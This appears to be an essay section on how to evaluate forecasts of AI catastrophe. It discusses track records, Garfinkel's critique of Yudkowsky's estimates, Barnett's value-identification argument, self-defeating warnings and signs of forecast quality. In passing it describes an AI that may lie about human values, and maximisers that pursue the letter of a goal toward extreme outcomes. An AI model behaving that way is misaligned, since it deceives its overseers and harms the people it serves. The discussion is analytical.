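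In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) credits the alarmed group's forecasting record and accepts recent advances as large as an independently verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. He remains sceptical that superintelligence will soon transform the world because he starts from low prior odds, reasoning that this would be the largest and fastest change in human history and that events on that scale almost never happen.

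The formula shows how Williams and Bregman can agree about the record and still reach very different conclusions. Suppose a record multiplies the odds by 8. Someone who began at 1 to 4 reaches 2 to 1, or 67%. Someone who began at 1 to 99 reaches 8 to 99, or about 7%. A figure like 7% wouldn't reassure Williams. He thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt only on the speed and scale of the change, not its direction, and that sceptics must allow for being wrong when governments decide what to do.

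So a good record of predicting AI capabilities should raise estimates of harm, but by a limited amount. A reader might think there is a 50% chance of very capable AI by some date and a 20% chance that it would then cause a catastrophe, which makes the combined risk 10%. If the correct predictions of people worried about AI persuade this reader that very capable AI is 90% likely, the risk rises to 18%. For it to go much higher, the reader would have to raise the 20% estimate, and the correct capability predictions aren't evidence for doing that. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel likewise thought a catastrophe more likely if AI progress is fast, but in the institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy barely correlated with their estimates of existential risk.

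### Garfinkel on deferring to Yudkowsky

Four years before Bregman's essay, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, used the same kind of reasoning in the opposite direction. Eliezer Yudkowsky had begun to say publicly that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone, and many people new to the subject took this seriously because he had thought about it longer than anyone. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, argued that Yudkowsky's estimate deserved no more weight than that of any other intelligent person who had spent a long time on the question. He offered six examples from Yudkowsky's past:

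- In 1999, aged about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010", and thought that by default it would lead to human extinction.
- In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.
- In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he expected a few programmers with a new insight and little computing power to produce an AI that would rewrite its own code and transform the world abruptly. Hanson gave more weight to computing power and data, which have since been central.
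- By the early 2010s he put the chance of doom at around 50%, on arguments that Garfinkel thinks had large gaps.
- He relied on the theorem about exploitable preferences, which Steve Omohundro had also used, to predict how advanced AI would behave.
- He never, as far as Garfinkel knew, publicly took account of these mistakes.

Garfinkel described the examples as cherry-picked and said a full review would make Yudkowsky look better. He also thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He did not dismiss the danger, and estimated the existential risk from misaligned AI this century at a low to mid single-digit percentage.

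The 1999 forecast is the most instructive because it is old, gave a date, and predicted extinction. The date for the technology was wrong. Nobody has built that kind of nanotechnology, so the claim that it would destroy humanity remains untested. The failed forecast is evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident about timing, and weaker evidence that he misjudges how dangerous a technology would be once it existed.

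Richard Ngo, an AI-safety researcher, objected strongly to the post. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but argued that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record, and that people without one have mostly never made a large claim. A reader who distrusts everyone with visible errors will therefore end up trusting people who repeat what others think. Ngo added that hindsight bias makes it hard to appreciate how much worse most people would have been at inventing the arguments for AI risk, because those arguments now look familiar. In his view, pioneers help others decide which ideas to take seriously, and their exact probabilities matter much less.

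Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that this is true for people choosing what to research but false for people choosing what to fund, because different probabilities of doom lead to very different budgets. He took Yudkowsky's estimate of doom to be 99.99%, a figure he knew only second-hand. At that probability, work to prevent extinction by engineered diseases would matter in only one future in 10,000. If the chance of doom from AI is below 50%, the same work keeps more than half its value.

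Garfinkel later published a list of what he thought he had got wrong. He said that he hadn't properly explained how to weigh Yudkowsky's errors against his years of thought, that he should have told readers how he had picked the examples, and that he might drop the one about preferences. He stood by the rest. He wrote that being first to an idea doesn't make someone the best judge of it, because pioneers become attached to their theories and one way to be early is to be more confident than the evidence allows.

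Ngo and Garfinkel were answering different questions, and each had the better argument on his own question. Yudkowsky's record is a good reason to read his arguments, but not to adopt his number. Ngo conceded that judging people's advice by outcomes is very noisy because history runs only once, which applies to Bregman too. He thought that examining people's reasoning helps distinguish good judgment from luck.

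### A dispute about what the forecast was

Scoring a prediction also requires agreement on what it was. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), Matthew Barnett asked whether Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, all of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, should now think alignment is easier than they had thought, since GPT-4 followed instructions and kept within moral limits fairly well. People often summarise his charge as "they said AI wouldn't understand human values, and it does", but Barnett opens with a note that he isn't saying this.

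His claim is narrower. An AI that understands human values may still lie about them or keep quiet, so understanding alone gives its makers nothing they can use. They would need a function that gives the value of any outcome, which they could, in theory, attach to a general-purpose system that maximises whatever it is given. Barnett calls finding this function the value identification problem. Yudkowsky had expected it to be hard because human values are complex, and because a powerful maximiser looks for extreme outcomes that fit the letter of its goal, like Wiener's factory that makes bottles until its owner is bankrupt. Barnett argues that GPT-4 comes close to solving the problem, since people can ask it which outcomes are good and get answers about as reliable as an average person's.

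Soares replied that he had never thought teaching an AI ethics was the hard part, and that he only partly understood why GPT-4's good answers should matter. Other readers objected that knowing what people value isn't the same as caring about it, which Barnett had never denied. Another objection was that a rough description of human values may be good enough for a chatbot but fail badly when a far more capable system optimizes hard for it. Barnett answered by citing remarks from 2017 in which, as he read them, Yudkowsky treated a function of roughly GPT-4's quality as an important unsolved part of the problem.

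Everyone in this dispute could see how GPT-4 behaved, but they disagreed about what earlier texts had meant, and hindsight bias can easily distort both sides' readings. If Barnett is right, one premise of the old warning is weaker, but the warning could still hold because it is difficult to make a system care about human values. A sentence written in 2015 naming the behaviour that would count against the warning would have prevented most of the dispute.

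### Forecasts that outcomes can't score fairly

When a warning leads people to prevent the harm it predicted, the prediction turns out false. The millennium bug caused little disruption, which could mean that engineers removed a real danger or that the danger was never serious.

Places that did less to fix the fault provide better evidence. A hospital computer in Sheffield that still had the fault miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results for their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. The fault was therefore real, but Italy and some other countries spent far less on repairs than the United States and had few serious failures, which suggests that the forecasts exaggerated the scale of the problem. Defenders of the repairs reply that those countries depended less on computers and used software that others had already fixed.

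Bregman's forecast has the same problem. In his critique *Do we really need to panic about AI?*, Kevin Foster (2026) reports that Bregman's video version of the essay ends by telling viewers to call their representatives, protest and donate to AI-safety organisations. Foster finds this absurdly mild for someone predicting the end of the world. His complaint doesn't bear on whether the prediction is true. But if the calls and protests succeeded, no catastrophe would follow, and people would remember Bregman as another person who wrongly predicted one.

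Conditional forecasts, such as Yudkowsky and Soares's title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, can't be tested if the condition isn't met. Some prediction markets cancel all bets in that case. This is fair only if the condition is precise, because a forecaster who can decide afterwards what counted as "building it", or as enough time for safeguards, can always claim that the condition wasn't met.

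Survival is very weak evidence about whether an extinction forecast was sound. If one person gives extinction a 10% chance within ten years and another gives it 0.1%, the chance of survival is 90% on the first view and 99.9% on the second, a likelihood ratio of 0.90. A reader who started out thinking the two views equally credible would still give the pessimist's view a 47% chance of being right after ten safe years. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that even long safe records can mislead, because only survivors can look back, and to them the past will seem safe. Other philosophers dispute how much this should change anyone's estimate.

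### Checks that need no outcome

A reader can judge part of a forecast's quality on the day it appears, and the most useful sign is a mechanism, an account of how the event would come about. Wiener's 1960 warning had one, and its close match with the break-in at Hugging Face is better evidence of understanding than a correct date without reasons would have been. A mechanism also gives sceptics a specific claim to dispute, such as the self-improvement loop that the AI Futures Project openly says its forecast depends on.

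Forecasters can also name in advance the observations that would raise or lower their estimates. The sceptics and the concerned experts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration did this when they looked for cruxes. This limits both biases, because nobody can later reinterpret the observation. Many warnings and dismissals name no such observations, so the people who made them can treat any event as confirmation.

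Another good sign is a published record of how someone's views have changed. Holden Karnofsky, an influential funder of AI-safety work, at first publicly dismissed AI risk. According to Garfinkel, he later took it seriously and wrote an analysis of why he had been wrong. Garfinkel's own list of corrections is another example. Paul Christiano went further by writing down in advance how much an AI gold medal at the mathematical olympiad would change his views.

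People who use evidence properly can't expect in advance to revise their forecasts in one particular direction. Yet in every AI Impacts survey after the first, AI researchers brought forward their date for high-level machine intelligence. One such revision may be a response to surprising news, but a series of them suggests that the researchers were slow to learn from earlier surprises. The same test applies to someone whose P(doom) rises after every new model, whatever that model does.

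Finally, forecasters can answer questions whose outcomes will be known within a year or two. Their answers can show whether their probabilities are calibrated, but can't establish whether the chance of extinction is 1% or 10%, since skill at forecasting months ahead may not extend to decades ahead. Few of the people whose P(doom) estimates appear in newspapers have published a record that would let readers check their calibration.
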